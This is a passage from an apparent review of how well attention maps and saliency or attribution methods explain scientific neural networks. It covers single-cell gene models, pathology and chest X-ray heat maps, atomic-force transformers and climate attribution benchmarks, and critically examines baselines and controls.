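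Across all layers, 52.4% of Geneformer's 82,525 features and 31.0% of scGPT's 24,527 matched at least one database entry. These matches are evidence that the models group genes in ways biologists recognise. They are only weak evidence that the models have learned gene regulation, because genes in the same pathway are often co-expressed, and the study does not compare the result with an untrained network.

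Kendiukhov then set 50 of Geneformer's features to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's output. The typical change was 2.36 times as large for genes in the feature's matched set as for other genes. Unlike the scoring of the head ablations, this test uses the model's own output. But part of the effect is built into the test, because each feature was labeled using the genes that activate it most, and removing a feature most directly affects those genes. The same test on scGPT found no specificity, with a ratio of 0.98, perhaps because the test replaced every gene's real expression value with 1.0.

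The test of regulation used 100 silenced genes, including 48 transcription factors in TRRUST. Silencing changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases, but the changed features matched the factor's known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%). Features trained on cells from more tissues raised this to five (10.4%), but none of the original three was among them, which suggests chance variation.

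Kendiukhov takes this as evidence that Geneformer has learned very little about regulation. The result suggests this, but the test was hard to pass because it used only 20 cells per silenced gene, and fewer than three features changed on average. It also doesn't show how many of the 48 factors could have passed. If the known targets of only ten of them respond measurably in K562 cells, three successes would be a much better result. Running the same enrichment test on the measured RNA counts, without Geneformer, would settle this.

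### Tracing effects between features

A second March study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), set features to zero in one layer and recorded how features in later layers changed. It found 96,892 connections across the two models. When both connected features had database labels, they shared at least one label in 53% to 69% of cases, depending on the model and data. One chain in Geneformer leads from DNA damage to a halt in cell division, a sequence that also occurs in real cells.

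Kendiukhov tested whether these connections predict what happens when a gene is silenced. He converted them into predictions about pairs of genes and compared 282,250 of the predictions with the K562 experiments. The predicted direction, up or down, was right for 56.4% of pairs. The predicted and measured sizes of the effects were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.038.

The study compares the 56.4% with a chance level of 50%, but chance could be higher. About 80% of the connections in the main Geneformer analysis have the same sign. If 80% of the predictions for genes also share one direction, and 60% of the measured changes go in that direction, predictions and measurements would agree in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of cases, even if the predictions contained no information about particular genes. Shuffling the predictions among the pairs would give an estimate of the chance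 level to compare with the 56.4%.

Kendiukhov also checked, for each of 599 silenced genes, whether its predicted targets were overrepresented among the genes that responded. This was true for 36 of the silenced genes (6.0%), but about 30 would pass the threshold by chance.

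## Medical images: heat maps checked against gene activity and radiologists

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. A digital scan of a slice is far too large for most neural networks to process at once, so researchers cut it into thousands of small square patches. Labelling every patch would take pathologists too long, so the network usually gets one label for the whole slide, such as "tumour" or "normal", and has to learn which patches matter.

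The standard design is attention-based multiple instance learning. An encoder, which is an image network trained beforehand, converts each patch into a vector zᵢ. A small attention network gives each vector a score eᵢ:

eᵢ = wᵀ(tanh(Vzᵢ) ⊙ σ(Uzᵢ))

Here w, V and U are learned, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, so it gates the tanh part. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights aᵢ. The model adds up the weighted vectors, s = Σ aᵢzᵢ, and a classifier predicts from s. Each patch has a single weight, instead of one for every other patch as in a transformer. Colouring the patches by weight gives a heat map of the tissue.

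The attention weights only rank patches within one slide, so some patches can stand out even if all the tissue is healthy. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, add that training rewards only correct slide labels, and that quirks of staining can also raise a patch's weight. They developed a test of whether a high-attention patch differs from a similar patch of normal tissue. The test corrects for the researcher having picked both patches after seeing the data.

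### Attention and gene activity in glioblastoma

Pathologists normally judge these heat maps by eye. *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (Srikanthan, Jamzad and colleagues, June 2026) instead compared them with spatial transcriptomics, which measures the RNA from thousands of genes at many small spots across a slice of tissue. The models never receive the RNA data, so it provides an independent check.

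The study used slides of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. It compared five encoders trained on large collections of tissue slides (CONCH v1.5, UNI v2, Virchow2, GigaPath and H-Optimus-1) with ResNet50, an older network trained on ordinary photographs. For each encoder, the team trained attention networks and classifiers on 433 slides from 171 patients to predict five changes in the tumour's DNA: extra copies of the genes EGFR or PDGFRA, mutations in TP53 or IDH1, and loss of CDKN2A.

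The predictions were modestly accurate. For models trained on one change at a time, the average AUROC ranged from 0.565 for ResNet50 to 0.680 for H-Optimus-1. On 107 patients from another collection, the averages ranged from 0.675 to 0.759. IDH1 raised these averages, as every encoder scored above 0.9 on it. UNI v2 rose from fifth to first, while ResNet50 was last both times.

Srikanthan and colleagues then took 18 other glioblastoma samples with about 69,000 spots in total. They ran the trained models on the image patch centred on each spot, which gave every spot an attention weight to go with its RNA measurements. Within each sample, they compared the 10% of spots with the most attention to the 10% with the least on 87 signatures, each a gene or set of genes that indicates a process or cell type. They report the size of each difference as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two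 averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Type of signature | Number | Average Cohen's d | Share of comparisons significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pathways, such as DNA repair | 13 | 0.329 | 78% |
| Glioblastoma subtypes | 4 | 0.295 | 79% |
| Glioblastoma gene programmes | 14 | 0.194 | 72% |
| Cell types | 12 | 0.068 | 37% |
| Single genes | 44 | 0.055 | 25% |

Even the largest of these averages is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random high-attention spot scores higher than a random low-attention spot about 59% of the time when d is 0.329, and about 52% of the time when d is 0.055. The comparison also leaves out the middle 80% of spots, where any difference would be harder to see.

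The strongest matches were DNA repair (0.408) and oxidative phosphorylation (0.398), which is how cells use oxygen to release energy. Two gene sets active in dividing cells came next. The score for T cells, a type of immune cell, was 0.002. Srikanthan and colleagues conclude that attention captures coordinated programmes of many genes rather than individual molecular events.

Averaging could produce much of this difference between pathways and genes. Suppose every gene in a pathway has a d of 0.055 and the noise in each gene is independent. Averaging 36 genes doesn't change the difference between the two groups of spots but divides the noise by √36, or 6, so the pathway has a d of 0.33. Genes in real pathways are co-expressed, which weakens this effect, but many pathways contain far more than 36 genes.

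Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the cell-type signatures are also sets of genes and scored only 0.068. But some single genes showed very large differences despite the low single-gene average. BCAN had a d of 1.222 with H-Optimus-1, and SNAP25 had a d of 0.896 with GigaPath, both far above any pathway average. Positive and negative values for different genes may partly cancel out in the average. The table is therefore weak evidence that attention follows pathways more than genes.

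### Smooth maps and biological matches

The study also measured how smooth the heat maps were, using Moran's I:

I = (N / W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

N is the number of spots, xᵢ is the attention at spot i, x̄ is the average attention, wᵢⱼ in the simplest version is 1 if spots i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the wᵢⱼ. The measure is high when neighbours have similar values, close to 0 when the values are scattered at random, and negative when neighbours tend to differ. For example, four spots in a row with attention 1, 1, 0, 0 have an I of 0.33, and rearranging them as 1, 0, 1, 0 gives −1.

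ResNet50 had the smoothest maps, with a Moran's I of 0.595, compared with an average of 0.464 for the five newer encoders. But its maps matched pathways less closely, with an average d of 0.161, compared with 0.363 for the newer encoders. CONCH v1.5 had the least smooth maps (Moran's I of 0.363) and one of the strongest pathway matches (d of 0.403). Someone judging by eye might well have preferred ResNet50's large, tidy regions.

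This is a useful warning against trusting a map just because it looks orderly, but six encoders are too few to show a general relationship. The ranking of encoders can also change with the data. On ordinary stained slides, *Fluoroformer* (2024) reports a Moran's I of 0.054 for a ResNet encoder and 0.353 for UNI, so the older network, ResNet, had much rougher maps there.

### What a match with gene activity can show

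Tumour tissue differs from healthy brain tissue in the activity of thousands of genes. Its cells divide more, repair more DNA and use energy differently. A map that only marked the parts of a slide with the most tumour cells would therefore match many pathways, whatever the model had learned about EGFR or TP53. Srikanthan and colleagues regard attention to the tumour as a consistency check, since the tumour is where the DNA changes are. They acknowledge that the matches could come from shared features of the tissue's appearance rather than a causal link to the predicted changes.

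One sign of this problem is that the variation in the matches came mainly from differences between samples, and the choice of encoder and prediction task explained little of it. On the original patients, no encoder trained on PDGFRA alone scored above 0.548 at predicting it. If the PDGFRA maps match the pathways about as well as the IDH1 maps do, the match has little to do with whether the model has learned how those DNA changes alter the tissue.

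As controls, the study used tissue from patients outside the training data, corrected for the large number of comparisons, and included ResNet50 as a baseline. ResNet50's match was weaker, so the procedure alone does not guarantee a strong one. But the study did not compare the maps with random maps of similar smoothness, with an untrained attention network, or with random sets of genes.

Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, showed how much the first of these can matter. They made 10,000 brain maps by assigning random numbers to regions, then tested whether each map matched known categories of genes. In mice, the average category matched 1.5% of the random maps, compared with 0.002% when they also scrambled the gene data. The average rose to 2.8% for random maps that were as smooth as real ones, and one category matched 37% of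 them. Genes in the same category are often co-expressed across the brain, so a map that matches one gene by chance usually matches many.

The respiratory electron transport chain, a central part of oxidative phosphorylation, matched 19% of the non-smooth random maps in mice. Fulcher and colleagues used a different test from the glioblastoma study, so these rates do not apply directly to it. But the same problem affects the shares of significant results in the table, because the glioblastoma study's t-test treats neighbouring spots as independent. Comparing with random gene sets would not fix this, because that comparison failed in the brain data. Fulcher and colleagues recommend randomising the maps instead.

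Chance is a less likely explanation for the average d of 0.329, because random maps should match a pathway positively in some samples and negatively in others, giving an average close to zero over 18 samples. A more serious alternative explanation is that the attention maps may simply show how much tumour each spot contains. To test this, one could calculate the same d values for a map of cell density, or repeat the comparison using only spots inside the tumour. If attention adds nothing in these tests, the result would resemble Geneformer's, whose attention added nothing to simple properties of single genes. Training the attention network on shuffled labels would show how much of the match comes from the encoder alone.

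An earlier study of ovarian cancer, *Spatial transcriptome reveals histology-correlated immune signature learnt by deep learning attention mechanism* (Ng, Wong and colleagues, 2025), did restrict the comparison to tumour regions. The researchers trained a network to predict from a slide whether a patient would survive for at least three years. The network's attention had a correlation of 0.31 with an immune signature in one sample and 0.24 in another. They had picked this signature from 5,219 candidates because it best separated patients with high and low predicted survival scores. The signature comes from an experiment on white blood cells infected with the bacterium that causes tularaemia, so it is hard to interpret in ovarian cancer. Two samples are also too few to support their suggestion that the model predicts survival by detecting specific immune activity.

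None of these comparisons tests whether a slide model relies on the patches it weights most. *GCE-MIL* (2026) reports that existing attention-based methods fail tests of sufficiency (whether the highlighted patches alone support the prediction) and necessity (whether the prediction gets worse without them). The paper uses this result to motivate its own method.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

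Earlier work on chest X-rays included some of the controls that the glioblastoma study lacks. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight attribution methods on networks that detect pneumonia or pneumothorax (air around a lung, which can make it collapse). They measured how well each saliency map matched the region experts had marked, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

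The simplest baseline was the average of the marked areas in the training and validation images. It shows where the condition usually appears and ignores the X-ray being tested. For pneumothorax, this average scored 0.142. Only XRAI scored significantly higher, at 0.224, while three other methods did about as well as the average and four did worse. A network trained directly on the experts' outlines scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the average scored 0.465, XRAI 0.519, and a network trained on the marked boxes 0.596.

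Arun and colleagues also replaced the classifiers' learned weights with random ones. A saliency method passed if its maps then changed at least as much as maps of two different X-rays usually differ. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. XRAI failed on both, although it had matched the experts best. It highlights whole regions of an image, and these may look similar whatever the classifier has learned. Its maps matched the experts less well with random weights, however, so they depended at least partly on what the model had learned.

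The repeatability test compared maps from two separately trained networks of the same kind, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. On pneumothorax, the scores ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad, which averages maps over slightly altered copies of the image, to 0.643 for XRAI. Two networks trained on the outlines scored 0.976. Low repeatability is a problem for a doctor who wants to know where the disease is, but it does not prove that a map is unfaithful to its network, because the two classifiers may rely on different evidence.

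A mismatch with the experts' outline is also ambiguous, since either the map or the classifier could be at fault. Patients with a pneumothorax often have a chest tube, and much of the tube may lie outside the marked area. If a classifier used the tube as a shortcut, a map that correctly highlighted the tube would score poorly. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

CheXlocalize, a public set of radiologists' outlines, was used to compare saliency maps with human performance. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and three others drew their own for comparison. The best of the seven methods was generally Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the patterns detected in a network's last convolutional layer. Its overlap with the reference was 24.0% lower than the second group's on average, and 76.2% lower for lung lesions. The highest point on its maps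 fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose. This happened even when the classifier was accurate. For devices such as tubes and pacemakers, it had an AUROC of 0.969, but the highest point was inside the outline only 35.5% of the time.

### Newer models and tests

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) still finds a gap between heat maps and radiologists. Grad-CAM's highest point was inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. On a different set of X-rays, the convolutional network's map hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time. That score is less impressive because the heart is in roughly the same place in every image, so a fixed mark could also do well.

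*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays in words. Their attention never overlapped the radiologists' boxes more than it overlapped shifted or random boxes. One model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so a heat map over the image could hardly explain its answers. Training models on where radiologists look did not reliably improve the match. In *CheXthought* (2026), the average correlation between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' attention was 0.083 without such training and −0.004 with it.

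Making a heat map match experts better can make it less faithful to the model. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tested PACE, a new way of drawing maps, on three network designs. PACE agreed better with radiologists' boxes when the required overlap was loose, but less well with a map of which areas changed the classifier's output when the researchers covered them up.

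Tests that cover up parts of an image have their own difficulty, because the result can depend on how the parts are covered. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in the order given by each map and tracked the model's confidence, where a lower average score means the map found more influential patches. When they painted the patches black, random order scored 0.355 and Grad-CAM scored 0.347, a negligible difference. When they instead blocked the patches inside the transformer's attention calculation, random order scored 0.512 and Grad-CAM scored 0.336. Black squares probably disrupt the model wherever they are, because its training data contained nothing like them.

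With the second procedure, attention from the last layer scored 0.407 and attention rollout scored 0.413. Both did clearly better than random order, so attention contained some information about what this model used. But the model classified only 57% of the scans correctly, and Poolpol and colleagues caution that the methods may rank differently for stronger models.

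## Physics: atomic forces and climate maps with known answers

In some areas of physics, researchers know the equations that govern a system, so they can calculate what an explanation should show instead of relying on an expert's judgement. They have tested explanations this way for networks that predict the energy of molecules and networks that predict climate or weather.

### Attention between atoms

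A molecule's energy depends on the positions of its atoms, and the force on an atom depends on how quickly the energy changes as that atom moves. Chemists usually calculate both with density functional theory, a slow approximation to quantum mechanics. A network that has learned to imitate these calculations runs much faster, which makes it easier to simulate how molecules move.

In *TorchMD-NET*, Thölke and De Fabritiis (2022) built a transformer for this task and trained separate versions on three datasets. QM9 has about 134,000 small molecules, each in its lowest-energy shape. MD17 has simulations of moving molecules such as aspirin and benzene, and ANI-1 has 22 million distorted shapes of small molecules.

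They combined the layers with attention rollout, then averaged the attention for each pair of elements, such as carbon attending to hydrogen. The QM9 version put most of its attention on carbon and little on hydrogen, while the MD17 and ANI-1 versions put a lot on hydrogen. They compared these averages with how often each pair of elements bonds, to check that attention did not simply follow the most common bonds. Carbon-hydrogen bonds are common in all three datasets, so bond frequency can't explain the difference.

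Next, they moved single atoms in QM9 molecules by 0.4 ångströms, more than a third of a typical carbon-hydrogen bond length. Attention to the moved atom rose for carbon and oxygen in every version. For hydrogen, it rose only in the ANI-1 version and fell in the QM9 version.

Thölke and De Fabritiis suggest that the energies in QM9 don't depend strongly on the hydrogens' exact positions. A likely reason is that in a molecule's lowest-energy shape, the heavier atoms largely determine where the hydrogens sit. Ignoring hydrogen would then be a shortcut that works only for molecules in that shape.

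They also retrained the network without hydrogen atoms. The energy error rose from 6.4 to 20.8 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) on QM9, and from 5.3 to 137.6 meV on moving aspirin. This result supports their reading of the attention maps, and it is better evidence than the maps because it measures accuracy directly. But the error on QM9 more than tripled, so hydrogen mattered there even though it received little attention.

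The displacement test has a weakness. TorchMD-NET uses the distance between two atoms to calculate their attention weight, so moving an atom changes its weights whatever the network has learned about energy. Running the same test on an untrained network would show how much of the change comes from the design. The network also replaces softmax with a function that can give negative weights, and multiplies the result by a cutoff:

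φ(d) = ½ (cos(πd/5) + 1) for d up to 5 ångströms, and 0 beyond

The cutoff function equals 0.5 at 2.5 ångströms. If attention in this network falls with distance, that is at least partly because Thölke and De Fabritiis designed it to.

### Attention that falls with distance

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with no such cutoff on energies and forces from OMol25, a large collection of density functional theory calculations. The model has nearly the same design as the language model LLaMA 2. Its input is a list of elements and coordinates, plus the molecule's total charge and spin.

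Kreiman and colleagues plotted average attention against the distance r between atoms and found that it fell roughly as 1/r² in the early layers and 1/r in the later ones. They describe the learned interaction strength as mirroring electrostatics, because the force between two electric charges falls as 1/r² and their energy as 1/r. Early-layer attention also dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, the range where designers of other networks usually place their cutoffs.

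The network learned, without being told, that nearby atoms usually matter more, but that is much less than learning a force law. The electrostatic force also depends on the two atoms' charges, which determine whether it attracts or repels. Softmax weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish attraction from repulsion. A more specific test would compare pairs of atoms at the same distance but with different charges.

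An average over many heads can also follow 1/r² when no single head does. Suppose an atom has neighbours at 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. Of seven heads, four attend only to the nearest neighbour, two split their attention equally between the nearest two, and one spreads it equally over all three. The average weights are 0.762, 0.190 and 0.048, a ratio of 16 : 4 : 1, which matches 1/r² exactly. But these heads use only the order of the neighbours. If the farthest one moved out to 8 ångströms, its weight would stay the same, while a 1/r² law would cut it to a quarter.

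Some of the real heads behave like this. Kreiman and colleagues found one head that attends almost entirely to the nearest atom, another whose attention peaks at the fourth nearest, and a third whose attention rises with distance. In the later layers, much of the atoms' attention also shifts from other atoms to tokens that describe the whole molecule, so the 1/r curve describes only part of what those layers do.

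Kreiman and colleagues also measured the radius that contains 90% of each atom's attention. In later layers, this radius was larger for more isolated atoms, as was a reference radius calculated from the atoms' charges. This match is weak evidence, because an isolated atom's neighbours are farther away, so the radius would grow even if every atom spread its attention equally. The early layers are more informative, because their radius stayed nearly constant and was close to a reference based on how atoms share electrons.

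The best evidence that attention can reflect a physical law comes from a planted one, as in the drug-binding experiments with invented rules. Kreiman and colleagues took real molecular shapes and replaced their energies with a simple sum over all pairs of atoms:

E = Σ 1/rᵢⱼ^α, with α = 1, 2 or 4

They trained networks on each version and fitted an exponent to the attention. The fitted exponents rose with the planted ones (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). They were far from the true values in small networks trained on little data, but came closer as network size and the amount of data increased. Only the law differed between versions, so it must have caused the change in attention.

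However, a high R² is easy to reach with only three exponents, and the invented law treats all atoms alike and has no negative terms. The networks also learned only energies in this test, so the result doesn't support interpreting an exponent of 2 in the early layers as a force.

A transformer could also compute such a law without its attention map showing it. Kreiman and colleagues sketch how a head could produce weights proportional to exp(−σr²), where σ sets how quickly they fall. A weighted sum of such curves can approximate any inverse power, because, for example,

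1/r² = ∫₀^∞ exp(−r²t) dt

The multipliers in that sum come from the value vectors and the output layer, which are not part of the attention map.

The network's predictions are more direct evidence of what it learned about forces. With one billion parameters, the network had an average energy error of 118 meV, compared with 130 meV for eSEN, a six-million-parameter network with physical symmetries built in. The larger network's force error was higher, at 18.4 meV per ångström compared with 13.0 for eSEN. It also closely reproduced the energy of two water molecules at different distances. But when a version of it predicted forces directly, energy drifted significantly in simulations that should conserve it. Kreiman and colleagues fixed this by retraining the network to calculate forces from its predicted energy, a physical constraint they added themselves.

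### Gradients and contributions

Some heat maps of climate networks show gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in an input. Others show contributions, which measure how much of the output is due to an input having its current value instead of a reference value.

With zero as the reference for both inputs, the function F = 3a + b² equals 4 at a = 0 and b = 2. Input a contributes 3 × 0 = 0 and b contributes 2² = 4. But the gradients are 3 for a and 2b = 4 for b, so a gradient map would shade a strongly although it contributed nothing. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 8, which is right for a but twice too large for b. Integrated gradients gives the correct 0 and 4, because b's gradient averages 2 between b = 0 and b = 2.

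Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, applied the same idea to a problem that resembles climate prediction. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. The values were departures from the seasonal average, and they varied together across the map as in the real ocean. The target was a sum of known functions, one per grid point:

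F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each function consisted of straight segments with different slopes and was zero at the average temperature. The true contribution of point i, compared with an average ocean, is therefore exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ). A network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained just over 99% of the variation in the target on the other 100,000. Mamalakis and colleagues then correlated the heat maps with the true contributions.

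| Method | Score for each grid point | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output | About 0 |
| Smooth gradient | Slope averaged over noisy copies of the map | About 0 |
| Input × gradient | Temperature times slope | About 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Temperature times average slope from the reference | About 0.8 |
| Occlusion | Change in output when the point is set to zero | About 0.8 |
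| Layer-wise relevance propagation, z rule | Share of the output, passed back layer by layer | About 0.8 |

The gradient maps failed because a slope doesn't show whether the water was warmer or colder than average. If warming in one place raises the output, colder-than-average water there lowers it, but the slope is positive in both cases. The gradients may have been accurate as gradients. A plain linear regression that explained only 65% of the variation gave better contribution maps (about 0.55) than the gradients of the far more accurate network.

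Another common version of layer-wise relevance propagation counts only positive signals inside the network. In one example, it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the prediction, although the Atlantic had lowered it.

Mamalakis and colleagues expected correlations below 1 because the network only approximates the true function. Correlated inputs probably lower them further. If two neighbouring points always had the same temperature, the functions 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ would give identical predictions but divide the credit between the points differently. The benchmark is easier than the real climate in one respect, because the effect of one grid point never depends on the value at another.

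Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) followed up with image networks in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. They tested whether heat maps could explain a network that decides if circles or squares cover more of a picture. One problem they report is that some methods always give an input of zero a score of zero, so they would never highlight an empty area, even when it matters to the prediction.

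### One temperature, four references

Contributions also depend on the reference. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network on maps from 70 runs of a climate model and tested it on ten other runs. The network had to use one year's temperature map to estimate the global average temperature that greenhouse gases and other outside influences would produce without natural fluctuations such as El Niño. It correctly predicted 15.4°C for the simulated year 2022. They then explained this prediction using four different references.

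| Reference map | Prediction for the reference | Difference to explain | Areas that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | Almost 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the area between 55°S and 55°N, part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

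Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference. The first row uses zero, a very common reference, but it reveals little about what the network uses to detect global warming.

The simulated 2025 had a strong El Niño-type pattern in the tropical Pacific, but the maps did not highlight it. Mamalakis and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned to ignore such fluctuations. This is plausible, but here they had no known contributions to check it against. Researchers could test it by adding the same pattern to other input maps and seeing whether the prediction stays the same.

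### Forecasts and exact sensitivities

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used a system that is tiny but has real interactions. The Lorenz-63 equations describe a simplified flow of heated fluid with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system circles around one of two lobes, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and sometimes crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a small change can determine which lobe it enters next. A small network learned to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999).

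Higgs and colleagues calculated exact derivatives from the equations, showing how each variable affects the later state, and used them to build separate references for gradients, input × gradient and integrated gradients. With one exception, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. A correct gradient map can therefore look badly wrong to someone who expects it to show each variable's contribution.

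The explanations tended to agree least with the equations on the stable parts of the lobes, where the forecasts were best. Small errors hardly grow there, so a network can make good forecasts with the wrong sensitivities. The measure of agreement may also explain part of this pattern, because it compares the direction of all the scores together. Near the crossing region, one direction dominates, so a network that gets that direction right shows high agreement even if the rest is wrong. Instability was also only weakly correlated with forecast error (rank correlation 0.23).

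Researchers can make a similar comparison for real weather models, because forecasters have long calculated gradients from physical models to see which starting conditions affect a storm. The results so far are mixed. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2025 study of the storm Xynthia by Baño-Medina and colleagues, in which an AI model and a physical model both traced the storm's strengthening to the same narrow band of moisture. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, also from 2025, calculated such gradients for a model trained directly on weather observations, and Higgs and colleagues consider the resulting patterns physically coherent.

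But in 2026, Tian and colleagues found serious errors in GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Weather moves with the wind, so a forecast should depend on conditions upstream, but GraphCast's gradients lacked the expected upstream pattern. They also overstated the effect of moisture about tenfold. Because the gradients were numerically exact, the heat map accurately showed how the model responds to small changes, so the errors were in what the model had learned.

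## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. The baseline column also notes where nobody has run the most relevant comparison.

| Subject | What researchers highlighted | Known answer | Strongest baseline | Claim that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein contacts | Pairs of residues, by attention | Measured structures | Gremlin with larger alignments | A few heads contain good contact maps, which reflect evolutionary statistics |
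| Atom mapping | Pairs of atoms, by attention | Maps from software and from chemists | LocalMapper, trained on chemists' maps | One head matches most atoms correctly, with errors where the carbon skeleton reorganises |
| Reaction prediction | Parts of molecules, by integrated gradients | Known directing effects | Always answering "para" | The scores helped to reveal that the model ignored directing groups |
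| Drug binding | Atoms, mostly by integrated gradients | Invented rules, measured structures | Chance (nobody tried marking the outermost atoms) | Heat maps can expose shortcuts |
| Enzyme function | Residues, by attention | Recorded catalytic residues, laboratory tests | Conservation (untested against the best attention map) | Attention often falls on catalytic residues, even when the predicted function is wrong |
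| Gene regulation | Pairs of genes, by attention | Responses to silencing, known regulatory links | Variance of the responding gene | Attention contains biological information, much of it about single genes |
| Medical images | Patches of tissue, areas of X-rays | RNA measurements, experts' outlines | Usual location of the disease (no equivalent for tissue) | Tissue maps weakly match gene activity, and a few X-ray maps beat the baseline |
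| Physics | Pairs of atoms, points on climate maps | Invented laws, exact contributions | Linear regression (climate only) | Some attribution methods recover known contributions, and attention roughly follows an invented law |

### Maps as results and maps as reasons

For protein contacts, atom mapping and gene regulation, researchers wanted to use the map itself, so it mattered less whether the model relied on it. In the other cases, they mostly offered the map as a reason to trust a prediction or as evidence of what the model had learned. For those purposes, they need to show both that the map matches the known answer and that the model relied on the map.

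Using attention maps directly worked for finding residue contacts and matching atoms, but mostly failed for finding gene regulation. The training tasks probably explain much of this difference. Attention between residues in contact, or between matching atoms, directly helps a model fill in hidden residues and atoms. But any gene active in the same kind of cell helps a model fill in a hidden gene, whether or not it regulates that gene.

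The known answers also varied in quality. Measured structures don't depend on the models under test, but NameRXN's atom maps contained a mistake that RXNMapper shared, and databases of regulatory links are incomplete. Invented rules avoid both problems because the researchers know the whole answer, but they are simpler than real chemistry or biology.

### Choices made after seeing the results

If a model's 144 attention heads contained no information, about seven would still pass a significance test with a 5% threshold. Vig and colleagues corrected their tests for this. But as they say in the caption, they chose the heads in their opening pictures for how well those heads matched known contacts and binding sites, so the pictures add little evidence for the finding they illustrate.

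Choosing a head by its results does no harm if researchers then test it on new data, as Grandjean and colleagues did for atom mapping. But even a head or layer that passes this test may not do as well in a different experiment. Kendiukhov repeatedly chose Geneformer's best layer using some of the silenced genes and scored it on the others. This picked layer 15, which had an AUROC of 0.743, significantly higher than correlation did. But attention beat correlation for only 161 of the 280 genes, and the advantage reversed when researchers activated genes in the same cell line instead of silencing them.

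### Rare targets and simple rivals

Most of the maps were tested on rare targets, such as contacts, catalytic residues or genes that respond to silencing. When the target is rare, a map can beat chance many times over and a biologist can still learn little from it. For example, one TapeBert head put 64% of its strong weights on residues that cells chemically modify after building the protein. That is 80 times the background rate, because only 0.8% of all residues are modified this way. But the same head strongly favours cysteine, and a rule that marks every cysteine might also find many of the modified residues.

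A map can improve by one reasonable measure and get worse by another. Kendiukhov extracted gene networks from scGPT's attention on kidney cells, using three model sizes with three runs each. When the number of cells rose from 200 to 1,000, the F1 score of the top-ranked links fell in all nine runs. AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.93 as the number of cells grew. Both results can be correct, because AUROC rises when known links move from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, while F1 here depends only on the links at the top.

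Many of the simple baselines that did well describe one item at a time. Variance is a property of a single gene, and conservation is a property of a single residue. The usual location of pneumonia doesn't depend on the patient's X-ray. An attention map looks like a table of relationships, so readers can easily overlook that a whole column may be dark because of the one gene it represents.

### Correct highlights and unused information

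DeepECtransformer predicted the wrong function for YciO, even though its attention matched a real protein family. The Molecular Transformer predicted the right product, but the fluorine had a very low score. Checking only the highlighted features or only the prediction would miss one of these errors.

A model can also contain correct information that it hardly uses, as LatentChem did in its internal vectors. The same could be true of ESM-2's contact heads.

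Different methods can also locate the same information in different parts of a model. Vig and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict contacts, some from TapeBert's internal vectors and some from its attention weights. Information about contacts built up gradually over many layers in the internal vectors but appeared mainly in the last one or two layers in the attention weights. The researchers point out that internal vectors show what information a model holds but not necessarily how it uses that information.

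### From an accurate model to a claim about nature

Suppose a model were perfectly accurate and its explanation perfectly faithful. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that these two facts alone would still not justify the conclusion that nature works the way the explanation describes. One can set out their argument in four steps:

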